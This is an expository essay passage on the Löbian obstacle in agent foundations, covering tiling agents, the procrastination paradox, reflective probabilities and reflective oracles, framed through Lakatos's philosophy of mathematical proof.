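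When φ is the false sentence 0 = 1, the assumption □φ → φ is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies that T can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes this in a footnote, but uses Löb's theorem for a positive result, that programs can cooperate when they read each other's code.

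### One successor and two buttons

Suppose the goal is to open a gate, and the successor must press one of two buttons. The left button opens the gate and the right one doesn't. The parent has proved both facts in T from the wiring diagram and is now deciding whether to build the successor. It reasons as follows.

1. The successor will press left or right, and will press a button only if T proves that the button opens the gate.
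2. If it presses left, the gate opens.
3. If it presses right, then T proves G(right). But T also proves that G(right) is false, so T is inconsistent.
4. To rule out step 3, the parent must prove that T is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, it can't do so unless T is in fact inconsistent.

Anyone who believes that T is consistent can see that the successor will press left, but the parent can't reach this conclusion in T from the successor's rule. The same result follows more generally from Löb's theorem, because T proves □G(right) → G(right) only if it proves G(right), which is false.

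If both buttons opened the gate and T proved it, the parent could approve the successor immediately. But the successor's checking would contribute nothing to the approval, since the parent could also approve a machine that pressed buttons at random.

The parent can approve the successor another way in this example. If the successor searches possible proofs in a fixed order and presses the first button that it proves will work, the parent can run the same search and see that the successor will press the left button. This violates the Vingean principle, and it is practical only because the problem is small enough for the parent to solve itself.

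Adding the missing principle as an axiom helps for one generation. A stronger theory can include the axiom that whatever T proves is true, and a parent using that theory can approve a successor limited to T. But by Löb's theorem, a theory that included this axiom about its own proofs would prove every sentence, including that both buttons open the gate. An inconsistent theory is especially dangerous in an agent of this kind because it justifies every action.

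### The hidden lemma

A plausible proof of the naive conjecture relies on a hidden lemma, that a sound reasoner can establish its own soundness. The proof is that the successor acts only on what T proves, and what T proves is true, so the successor's actions achieve the goal. A person with good reason to believe in T can argue this way, but the parent has to argue inside T, where "what T proves is true" must itself be a theorem. Löb's theorem refutes the lemma for T, even if everything T proves is true.

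In Lakatos's dialogue, Gamma's complaint about the cylinder is that nobody had held the "hidden" lemmas before the counterexample appeared. That complaint has less force here, because Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote out both what the parent proves and what it needs to prove. Anyone could then see that the two differ by a box, the provability operator, and that the two-button argument breaks down there.

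The refutation also makes an assumption about how T expresses provability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes a definition J. Barkley Rosser introduced in 1936, under which a proof of a sentence counts only if no proof of its negation comes earlier in the numbering. If T is consistent, the same sentences are provable under this definition as under the standard one. Yet T can prove its own "consistency" when consistency is stated using Rosser's definition.

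A successor that followed Rosser's rule would even pass the two-button test. The parent has a proof that the right button fails, so it can check that none of the finitely many earlier proofs is a proof of G(right). T then proves that the successor will never press right. But this works only because the parent already had a proof that the right button fails.

No such redefinition lets a consistent theory T prove that all its own proofs are sound. Let P be any predicate such that T proves P(A) whenever it proves A, and let μ be a sentence that T proves equivalent to ¬P(μ). If T proved P(μ) → μ, it would prove ¬P(μ), then μ, and then P(μ), which is a contradiction. An agent might need less, since it has to trust only proofs about its successor's actions, and this argument does not rule out that weaker trust.

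### What logicians knew and what the 2013 paper added

Gödel only sketched the proof of his second theorem in 1931. According to Richard Zach's essay *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’*, Gödel announced a sequel with a more general treatment but never wrote it, and David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed proof in 1939. Their derivability conditions were awkward technical lemmas that served that proof, and Löb later replaced them with a neater set. In Lakatos's terms, the derivability conditions are a good example of a proof-generated concept.

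Gödel pointed out in print in 1933 that general self-trust fails. In a remark quoted by Halbach and Visser, he said that no system containing arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true. If it could, it would prove its own consistency.

Löb's sharper result came from a different question. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable. Georg Kreisel replied that it depends on how one expresses provability, and gave odd definitions to show this. One of them, simplified, counts a sentence as provable if it has a proof and is not q, where q is the sentence that claims to be provable in this sense. The definition picks out the right sentences, but T refutes q. Henkin objected that such formulas do not really express provability, though he had not worked out an account of what a formula expresses. His objection looks like monster-barring.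 Löb's conditions exclude Kreisel's definition for a better reason, which is that the proof needs D2 and the definition violates it.

Löb at first proved his result only for Henkin's sentence, and the same referee suggested the general version. Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he was the referee. The general version matters for agents because G(b) is a sentence about buttons or valves, not about its own provability.

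The impossibility was already known, and the 2013 paper described an agent for which the old theorem has practical consequences. A mathematician who uses Peano arithmetic can keep proving theorems without a proof that the system is consistent, but the parent agent can't build its successor. The paper also stated that a solution should lead an agent to approve successors that share its goals and reason at least as well, without having to predict their actions. Yudkowsky's announcement presents the logical puzzle partly as preparation for harder problems that the paper left open, about agents that use probabilities or have limited computing power.

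A paper from outside MIRI suggests that the agents add some real difficulty to the Löbian obstacle, though a sceptic could call the obstacle a relabelling of Löb's theorem. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) separates permission to perform one action from general permission for a second agent to act. General permission is harder to give because it covers more than the second agent's judgement about one action. Weaver's approach handles a second agent that is allowed to think but not to act.

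The counterexample came earlier here than it usually does in Lakatos's account. Critics of Euler's formula found solids that violated it after mathematicians had come to believe it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had the counterexample available before they formalised their conjecture, and they say in their abstract that the most straightforward formalism runs into it. They therefore deserve little credit for the refutation. Their claim to progress depends mainly on whether the problem they posed leads to something better than the naive conjecture.

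### A local or a global counterexample

Whether the conjecture itself is false depends on what "the same standard of proof" means. If it means the same theory T, and the parent may use only the wiring diagram and the successor's rule, then the two-button case is a global counterexample. By Gödel's theorem, if T is consistent, adding the false axiom "T is inconsistent" produces no contradiction. Under that axiom, T proves everything, so a successor that presses the right button obeys its rule. T can't exclude this possibility, so the parent can't prove that the gate will open.

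But the phrase could also mean that the successor is as careful as the parent and reasons roughly as well. Löb's theorem refutes the obvious proof that a parent can approve such a successor, but that by itself makes the theorem only a local counterexample.

Some writers have drawn the stronger conclusion. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* infers that each agent in a line of successors must use a weaker theory than the one before, and identifies the Löbian obstacle with this decline. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) holds that the obstacle forbids "full certification" of a successor. Löb's theorem does imply that a consistent T can't prove its own soundness in general. To conclude that full certification is impossible, one also has to show that every certificate would need such a proof.

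Weaver's account of the 2013 paper counts against the pessimistic reading. The paper contains two constructions of an infinite sequence of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. This is possible even if each agent's theory is weaker than the one before, just as 1 + 1/n keeps shrinking as n grows but never falls below 1. Critics may still object to what the agents in these constructions have to believe.

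Other evidence comes from work on different kinds of agents. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and they sketch positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents a logic of knowledge and belief in which Löb's theorem is not derivable. Neither paper removes the obstacle for the original parent with its theory T, but they make it hard to maintain that no agent can have well-founded trust in a successor like itself.

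The counterexample would be global in the broader sense if someone proved that no agent can meet the whole list of requirements, whatever theory it uses and however it justifies its trust. Such a proof would resemble Arrow's theorem, which covers every method of combining voters' rankings into a collective ranking. Constructing an agent that meets the full list without absurd beliefs or a slow loss of ability would settle the matter the other way. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the research since 2013 as a search for conditions under which agents can reason about successors without inconsistency or excessive caution. That description fits the local reading, since there would be little point in the search if Löb's theorem had already shown that no such conditions exist.

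## Workarounds for the Löbian obstacle, sorted by Lakatos's responses

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) turns the naive conjecture about self-trust into a theorem with explicit conditions. Its agent has a fallback action and a clever but not fully trusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggestion only if it comes with a proof, in a theory T, that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's.

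Suppose an agent that uses a theory T receives a suggestion to rewrite itself as another agent of the same kind that uses a theory T′. The agent can prove that this is safe if T proves what the rewrite will lead to, that the new fallback is at least as good as the old one, and that whatever T′ proves is true. The last of these is the hidden lemma from the two-button case. Fallenstein and Soares made it a condition of the theorem, which is lemma-incorporation. But by Löb's theorem, no consistent T meets this condition when T′ is T itself, so the theorem does not cover the case that mattered most. Most of the workarounds try to find theories, goals or kinds of trust for which a similar theorem does apply.

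### Weaker successors

The simplest workaround extends the fix that worked for one generation to a sequence of theories. T₀ is ZFC, the standard theory of sets, and each later theory adds trust in the one before it. Each rewrite moves the agent down one theory, so an agent that starts with T₇ can justify seven rewrites before it reaches T₀ and can't justify another this way. Every theory in the sequence is consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite set that logicians often assume exists.

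This resembles Beta's retreat to convex polyhedra. The restriction is safe and comes from the proof, but it leaves out most of what people wanted from the conjecture. Fallenstein and Soares themselves find it unsatisfactory.

One could start at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀. An anonymous reviewer for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy suggested something similar, and Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that nobody at MIRI wanted to run such agents. He saw the obstacle as a symptom of a gap in the understanding of self-reference, which a large supply of trust would not fill. That reply is reasonable if the goal is understanding, though in making it Soares concedes that agents of this kind have an easy practical fix.

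Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of consistent theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each Tₙ proves that everything Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. An agent that uses Tₙ can therefore approve a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁, and this can continue forever. But Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that the theories are unsound, meaning that they prove some false sentences. A story about a button shows how much harm this can do.

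### The procrastination paradox

An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. Each day's agent can press the button or leave the choice to the next day's agent, which has the same goal and follows the same rule. The rule is to press unless there is a proof that someone will press later. On the bottomless ladder, the agent for day n uses Tₙ and reasons as follows.

1. Suppose today's agent leaves the button alone. Tomorrow's agent will either press it or not.
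2. If tomorrow's agent presses it, the goal is achieved.
3. If not, tomorrow's agent must have found a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that someone will press it later.
4. Whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, so someone will press it later.
5. Either way someone will press the button, so today's agent need not.

Every agent in the sequence reasons like this, so nobody ever presses the button, even though each agent has followed its rule and has a valid proof that the button will eventually be pressed. The theories stay consistent because none of them proves that the press will happen by any particular day, so no amount of waiting contradicts them.

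This is a global counterexample to the repaired conjecture that a line of agents will achieve its goal if each agent can prove the next one's theory sound. It is also a local counterexample because step 4 fails, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound when Tₙ₊₁ is not.

Fallenstein and Soares present the procrastination paradox using an agent that keeps one theory throughout. They note that the argument needs only enough trust in a successor's reasoning, so it may also threaten agents that do not use formal proofs. An agent that relies on ZFC cannot complete step 4, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. They therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". Researchers had been looking for a way to give agents more trust, and the paradox meant they also needed to stop that trust from justifying endless delay.

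### Goals that can fail only at a definite time

Fallenstein's note, which reports work with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013, repairs the infinite descending sequence of theories in which each theory proves the next one consistent. Each Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus an axiom stating that if n is not the code number of a ZFC proof of a contradiction, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, no n is such a code. Peano arithmetic can prove this for each particular n, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

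Every Tₙ is consistent if ZFC is, though this consistency may seem to come from nowhere. Suppose ZFC were inconsistent. Some first n would then code a contradiction, and the extra axiom of Tₙ would add nothing to Peano arithmetic. The theory above it would be Peano arithmetic plus the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and finitely many more such steps would lead to T₀. ZFC proves that all theories built this way are consistent, so it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that too, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem would make ZFC inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is as well. The later theories are then also consistent, because an inconsistency in any Tₙ₊₁ would produce one in Tₙ.

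Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough for a goal such as "the world is never destroyed". If that goal fails, it fails at some definite time, and a calculation can confirm the failure (assuming that a computer could in principle simulate the world). Tₙ₊₁ would then prove that the goal fails and, being consistent, couldn't also prove that it succeeds. Logicians call such claims Π₁ sentences, which assert that every number has some checkable property. "Someone will press the button" is not of this form, because however long the button goes unpressed, someone could still press it later.

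The restriction to Π₁ goals is the clearest example of lemma-incorporation in this literature. The original proof needed the successor's theory to be right about one kind of sentence, and Fallenstein kept just enough soundness for that step. The same condition rules out the button. The agents' theories also weaken only slightly. Each theory proves something that the next one can't, but from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's mathematical strength.

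Fallenstein and Soares then won back some of the excluded goals. Suppose an agent adds up rewards uₜ between 0 and 1 over an endless future, multiplying each by a discount factor γₜ, and the factors have a finite sum. To approve an action, the agent must prove that its total is at least that of the fallback, whose rewards are vₜ. That seems to require knowledge of the whole future. But it is equivalent to the claim that, for all numbers M and N,

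(γ₀u₀ + … + γ_M u_M) + (the sum of all γₜ after M) ≥ γ₀v₀ + … + γ_N v_N.

The second bracket is the most the action could still earn after time M. If all the quantities are computable fractions, each case is a finite calculation, so the whole claim is Π₁. Agents with discounted goals can therefore approve endless rewrites. They also have a reason to press buttons, because if a press tomorrow is worth half as much as a press today, an agent whose fallback is to press today can't justify waiting.

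The theorem still doesn't cover the Gödel machine, whose fallback is to keep running unchanged. It has to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than no rewrite. But it can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, and a machine with an inconsistent theory might accept any policy, including the best one. So it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

### One theory with a counter

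Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, *parametric polymorphism*, lets every agent in the line use the same theory. The theory adds a symbol, κ, for an unspecified natural number, and an axiom for each formula φ: if κ > 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

Suppose, for example, that an agent acts only if it can prove that no disaster will happen in the next κ steps. The parent knows that its successor will have proved the same thing, counting from one step later. The axioms let the parent conclude that the successor's first κ − 1 steps are safe. Together with the parent's own safe step, that makes the κ steps it needs. The successor can repeat the argument with the same κ, so κ doesn't shrink from one agent to the next.

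These axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. They are vacuously true when κ is 0. If they are true for one number, everything the theory proves is true for that number, which makes the axioms true for the next. Löb's theorem causes no trouble because the theory can't prove that κ is above 0. If it could, it would prove its own consistency.

The symbol κ is a proof-generated concept, since it isn't part of the ordinary idea of trust. Using it restricts the agent to goals that still make sense with a step missing, such as "no disaster for κ steps", and excludes goals such as "someone presses the button eventually". An outsider who sees that the axioms hold for every κ can conclude that disaster never comes, but the agent can't reach that conclusion by the same reasoning.

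*Model polymorphism*, Fallenstein's variant, replaces the number with a model, a mathematical structure in which the theory's sentences are true. The parent infers that what its successor has proved is true in a smaller model than the parent's own. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, one of the papers in Open Philanthropy's review, implements part of this in a program that checks proofs. A reviewer observed that the paper was motivated by self-updating programs but did not try the method on any. Soares agreed with the reviewer's overview and reported that the follow-on project had run into many practical problems.

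### Probabilities that are almost right about themselves

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász changed the kind of agent. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define its own truth. They assign a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences about P itself, and require that for all fractions a and b:

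if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So P assigns probability 1 to approximations of its own values, to any desired precision, but never to the exact values. A sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) < 1" shows why. If P(G) were below 1, P would assign probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", and hence to G, so P(G) would be 1. P(G) must therefore be 1. P then assigns probability 1 to "P(G) > 0.99", "P(G) > 0.999" and so on, and also to "P(G) < 1". The last statement is false, but the error is smaller than any positive number.

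The proof that such a P exists uses a fixed-point theorem. Each assignment P that obeys the laws of probability has a collection of assignments that are right about P in the sense above. The collection always has at least one member, which comes from a model of the base theory where the symbol for P stands for P's actual values. Any mixture of two assignments in the collection is also in it. If a sequence of P's converges, and a sequence of assignments chosen from their respective collections also converges, then the limit of the assignments is in the collection of the limiting P. Under these conditions, the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some P belongs to its own collection, which means that it is right about itself.

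The loss of precision makes the matching of limits work. If the limit of P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so do all values late in the series, and the matching assignments give probability 1 to this. With exact values the step fails, because every value in the series might be slightly below ½ even though the limit is ½. The proof therefore needs the strict inequalities, and G shows that the exact version is false anyway. Within the probabilistic setting, adding this condition is lemma-incorporation. As an answer to the original conjecture, it is closer to concept-stretching, because "trust" now means high probability.

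The result has two further drawbacks. It proves that P exists but gives no feasible way to compute it. Fallenstein and Soares also report that the system is subject to almost the same form of the procrastination paradox as proof-based agents. The laws of probability for sentences allow P to assign probability one to someone pressing the button one day while assigning probability zero to each particular day.

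Strengthening the principle is also hard. A P of this kind can assign probability 1 to the claim that it obeys the laws of probability. But the Alignment Forum post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that it can't assign positive probability to the claim that it both obeys those laws and satisfies an internal version of the reflection principle. The post leaves open whether a weaker internal principle would work.

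### New meanings for trust and consistency

Some workarounds redefine what the agent has to establish, which looks like monster-adjustment, Rho's way with the urchin.

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* begins with a machine that may act once it has proved a sentence A. One repair is to let it also act on a proof that A is provable, so that it can rely on an assistant's report. Neither rule covers a proof of "either A, or A is provable", though that should also be enough. Ignoring all mention of provability is worse, because it can turn a theorem into a false statement. Peano arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1. Without the references to proof, this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1".

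Weaver replaces provability with *assertibility*, where a sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. The logic allows inferring "A is assertible" from A but not the reverse, and it drops the rule that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, "this sentence is not assertible" can be refuted without contradiction. The system proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its consistency is assertible.

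Weaver can defend assertibility against the charge of monster-adjustment, which would hold if "assertible" were only a label for what the machine can't prove. If the starting theory is sound, the system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, and never proves that such a sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. So a machine that acts when it has proved an arithmetical goal assertible will not go wrong. For a machine with an assistant, assertibility seems to be a better concept than provability.

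It helps less when the parent and successor have the same powers. Weaver's *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025) rejects the general law "if A is assertible, then A" because people would justify the law by their confidence in all proofs, including proofs that use it. It suggests the weaker rule that someone who has proved A assertible may infer A. But Weaver's 2013 paper had found that each use of such a rule in a proof adds another layer of "it is assertible that" to what the system can conclude about the theorem. A parent doesn't know how often its successor will use the rule, so it doesn't know how many layers to remove.

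Sergei Artemov redefines consistency. Logicians usually express the consistency of Peano arithmetic as one formula, but *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) argues that this formula "distorted the original notion". In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Artemov interprets Hilbert's notion of consistency as an infinite series of statements of the form "derivation D contains no contradiction", one for each derivation. A *selector proof* is a procedure that produces a proof of each statement in the series, together with a proof that the procedure always works. Artemov gives one for the consistency of Peano arithmetic and formalises it in Peano arithmetic. Gödel's theorem doesn't forbid this because it concerns the single formula.

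According to *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025), a theory T can prove the consistency of a theory W in this way exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is T, this condition holds trivially. An argument in Weaver's paper shows how easily the result follows. If a derivation is harmless, meaning that it doesn't end in a contradiction, a calculation confirms this. Otherwise, T proves everything, including that the derivation is harmless. So T proves that each derivation is *provably* harmless, without proving that all of them *are* harmless.

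Weaver used this argument against one of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's desiderata. They had hoped for a theory that proves a general claim whenever it proves that each instance is provable. No consistent theory of the relevant kind can do this, because it would then prove its own consistency. But the parent needs a step of this kind to get from what its successor can prove to what is true. Selector proofs don't provide it, and *Provability of Consistency* (2026) states that they add no new theorems to Peano arithmetic. Artemov's definition may well be a better account of what Hilbert meant, and it is also useful because Peano arithmetic can give selector proofs for some theories stronger than itself. It would be monster-adjustment if it were used to answer the Löbian obstacle, although Artemov did not offer it for that purpose.

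Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* avoids Löb's theorem by dropping the principle that an agent who believes a claim also believes that it believes the claim. This principle is the counterpart of condition D3 in the theorem's proof. The paper replaces it with the principle that an agent may believe a claim only if it considers it possible that it knows the claim.

Ahrenbach's logic blocks one route to a contradiction but leaves another open. It keeps the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true and the rule that agents know every theorem, and Ahrenbach insists that a realistic logic must allow self-reference. Take a sentence p equivalent to "the agent does not know p". If the agent knew p, then p would be true and the agent would not know it. So the agent doesn't know p. This proves p, so by the rule the agent does know it, which is a contradiction. The derivation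 doesn't use the principle that Ahrenbach removed. His response is exception-barring, and like Beta's first list of exceptions it is incomplete. The logic is therefore weak evidence that agents can trust their own knowledge, though this objection doesn't apply to its belief operator.

### Recent work on agents that maximise expected utility

In 2025, Demski and colleagues instead asked when an agent that maximises expected utility would not want to change itself. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation.

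In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves self-modification, because one without it that leads to the same behaviour does equally well. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since nothing in this version corresponds to one agent trusting another.

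The other version chooses one action at a time, so it has to reason about its other choices and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button twice, with no memory of the first press. It wins $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If on the second press it thinks there is a 90% chance that it pressed red the first time, the expected value of pressing red is $4.50 and that of pressing green is $1. Such an agent would benefit from a modification that made it always press green.

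The main theorem therefore assumes that coordination problems of this kind don't arise. It also assumes that the agent knows its own decision rule, that the world is fair, and that each self-modification changes a single response without setting off others. Finally, it assumes that the agent values leaving a later choice to its own judgement at least as highly as the best specific plan. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Under these five assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it can't predict its own later actions.

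This is lemma-incorporation again, with each condition matched to a step of the proof. Researchers have started to weaken these conditions. *Tiling Without Omniscience* shows that if the agent's estimate in the fifth assumption is off by some amount, the conclusion is off by at most that amount. To disappear, the error would have to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, and do so for all self-modifications together.

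The conclusion is weaker than the one Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted, because an agent can have no wish to change and still be unable to recognise a good successor more capable than itself. The theorem also excludes modifications that lead to further modifications, so it doesn't cover the endless sequences that cause the procrastination paradox.

### Did the theory gain content?

A sceptic can point out that the original parent, using theory T, still faces the same obstacle as in 2013. Each workaround changes the theory, the goal or the meaning of trust, and the later ones mostly start afresh. Demski and colleagues need five assumptions to reach a more modest conclusion than the original.

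It is also unclear which systems need the result. Open Philanthropy's reviewers doubted that practical AI systems would meet the obstacle, because such systems reason by rules of thumb, and Soares agreed that principled probabilistic reasoners would probably avoid it. A commenter on Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* would prefer research that holds some top level of the system fixed. That may be enough for proposals such as Amin's, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, to let systems modify themselves only when the change comes with a proof. If a fixed program checks the proofs, it never has to approve its own replacement. On this view, each solution in the programme creates the next problem, as with Carnap's urns.

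The case for real growth rests mainly on work from 2013 and 2014. The bottomless ladder met the stated requirement, but the procrastination paradox showed that the requirement was wrong. Fallenstein's repair used a condition taken from the proof, and the work on discounted rewards extended the repair to goals that the condition had seemed to exclude. Lakatos's better methods are supposed to produce this sequence. Researchers who only wanted to avoid Löb's theorem would have had little reason to look for the paradox, since the bottomless ladder had already avoided the theorem.

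The paradox also reappeared outside the proofs it came from, in the probabilistic system. This is some evidence for Soares's reply to the reviewers that a rule of thumb probably won't work if the ideal it approximates doesn't. Demski and colleagues expect a related limit: a learning agent can't judge permanent self-modifications, because it can't see all their consequences in any finite time. So far this is only an intuition, but it resembles the Π₁ restriction, and under Lakatos's full procedure, mathematicians should look for the same lemma in other proofs.

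The early work therefore gained content, chiefly an understanding of which goals each agent in an endless line can safely pass to the next. There is less evidence that the later work did. Weaver's assertibility has a useful safety theorem for a narrow case, and the expected-utility results are still sketches with strong assumptions. The case for the expected-utility results would be much stronger if someone used them to derive the limit on permanent self-modification that their authors expect.

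## Reflective oracles: solving the grain of truth problem by restricting the agents

Agents that predict one another face a difficulty similar to the one the parent faces with its successor, because each must reason about something as capable as itself. Game theorists worked on this before MIRI did. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs by Bayes's rule, and always plays a best response to them. If every player gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, the players eventually predict one another accurately. Their play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

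Kalai and Lehrer call this condition a *grain of truth*. Without it, a player may never learn how the others behave, like the person who had ruled out the weighted coin.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Suppose each player has beliefs over some shared class of strategies and plays a best response to those beliefs. If the best responses lie outside the class, every player plays a strategy that the others had ruled out. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that class.

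*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies that solves the problem for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The class has one strategy for each time t: cooperate until t or until the opponent defects, then defect forever. It also includes a version that never defects first. Whatever a player believes about which of these the opponent is using, the best response is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, then defect forever. This strategy is also in the class. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, some best responses are outside it.

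Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that any Nash equilibrium gives a trivial solution in which each player's class contains a single strategy, but the players then have nothing to learn. At the other extreme, the class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive probability.

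### What Nachbar ruled out

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that the problem has no solution if the class must also be even-handed in certain ways. A 1996 version of the paper illustrates this with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each player thinks the other always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin every round.

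A best response for the first player is to copy the opponent's first move in every later round. The second player can likewise show the opposite of the first player's first move in every later round. Neither strategy is among the three. If both players adopt them, neither changes sides after round two, and the same player loses every round from then on. The loser has seen the winner change sides once, which rules out "always heads" and "always tails", so it concludes that it is facing a fair coin and sees no reason to change its strategy.

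Adding more strategies doesn't solve the problem. For any deterministic strategy s in this game, the opponent has a strategy s′ that beats it in every round. If s is a best response to a player's beliefs, the player must have been too sure that s′ would not occur to learn to predict it, because otherwise it would have planned to change its moves in response. But s′ is usually a simple variant of a strategy already in the class, such as the same program with heads and tails swapped, so an even-handed class also contains s′.

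Allowing random strategies does not necessarily avoid the argument, even though nobody can beat a fair coin in every round. Nachbar points out that if a randomising strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy that uses only moves the randomising one might make. The argument applies again if the class contains even one of these deterministic strategies.

The theorem covers repeated games in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy and both are sufficiently impatient. For Matching Pennies, it holds however patient they are. It rules out any class that meets all of these conditions:

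- Each player can learn to predict play for every pair of strategies in the class.
- Each player has a best response in the class.
- The class is "neutral": it does not depend on the payoffs, treats players and actions alike, does not shrink when a player gets more actions, survives trivial changes to a strategy, and contains a deterministic version of every randomising strategy.

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003) extends the result. Neither version shows that a non-neutral class must fail, and Nachbar does not claim that real players are likely to fail.

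### What Foster and Young ruled out

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, change the payoffs and place no restrictions on beliefs or learning rules. In their version of Matching Pennies, the players win ice cream, milkshakes, cola or crisps, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. These tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range of real numbers, once, before play begins.

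Suppose that after ten rounds player B expects A to show heads with probability 0.127. B will randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to B, which means that B's tastes must satisfy

0.127 u(buy cone) + 0.873 u(eat crisps) = 0.127 u(drink cola) + 0.873 u(buy shake).

Randomly drawn real numbers have zero chance of satisfying any given equation of this kind. There is only one such equation for each finite history of play, so the chance that B is ever exactly indifferent is also zero. The players therefore never randomise. But if both predicted well, each would foresee the other's move, and in Matching Pennies one of them would then want to change its own. So at least one player predicts badly in every round.

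This version assumes players who care only about the current round, but Foster and Young prove a similar result for players who plan ahead. In some games, with probability one over the draw of payoffs, some player never learns to predict. An outside observer may still see heads and tails in equilibrium proportions over the long run. The result depends on perfect rationality, since a player who tolerated tiny losses could randomise when two actions were nearly equal in value.

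The two results are global counterexamples to the hope that open-minded, rational players will always learn to predict one another. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem still holds, but its condition is much harder to meet than it looks. Both arguments also depend on assumptions about randomisation. Nachbar assumes that a player can always do without it, and Foster and Young assume that the players never have a reason to use it.

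### An oracle that may answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with a related puzzle. If two programs play Matching Pennies and each tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes. A halting oracle does not help, because it only answers questions about programs without an oracle, and the opponent now has one.

A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Does program M output 1 with probability above p?", where M outputs 0 or 1 and p is a fraction.

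- If the probability is above p, the oracle must answer 1.
- If the probability is below p, the oracle must answer 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

The hardest test is a machine M that queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability above ½, then does the opposite, outputting 0 if the oracle returns 1 and 1 if it returns 0. If the oracle returns 1 with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

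1. If 1 − x is above ½, the oracle must answer 1, so x = 1. Then 1 − x = 0, which is not above ½.
2. If 1 − x is below ½, the oracle must answer 0, so x = 0. Then 1 − x = 1, which is not below ½.
3. So 1 − x = ½, and the oracle answers 1 half the time.

Under every reflective oracle, this machine therefore outputs 1 with probability 0.5. If M asks about a threshold of 0.3 instead, the same steps show that it outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

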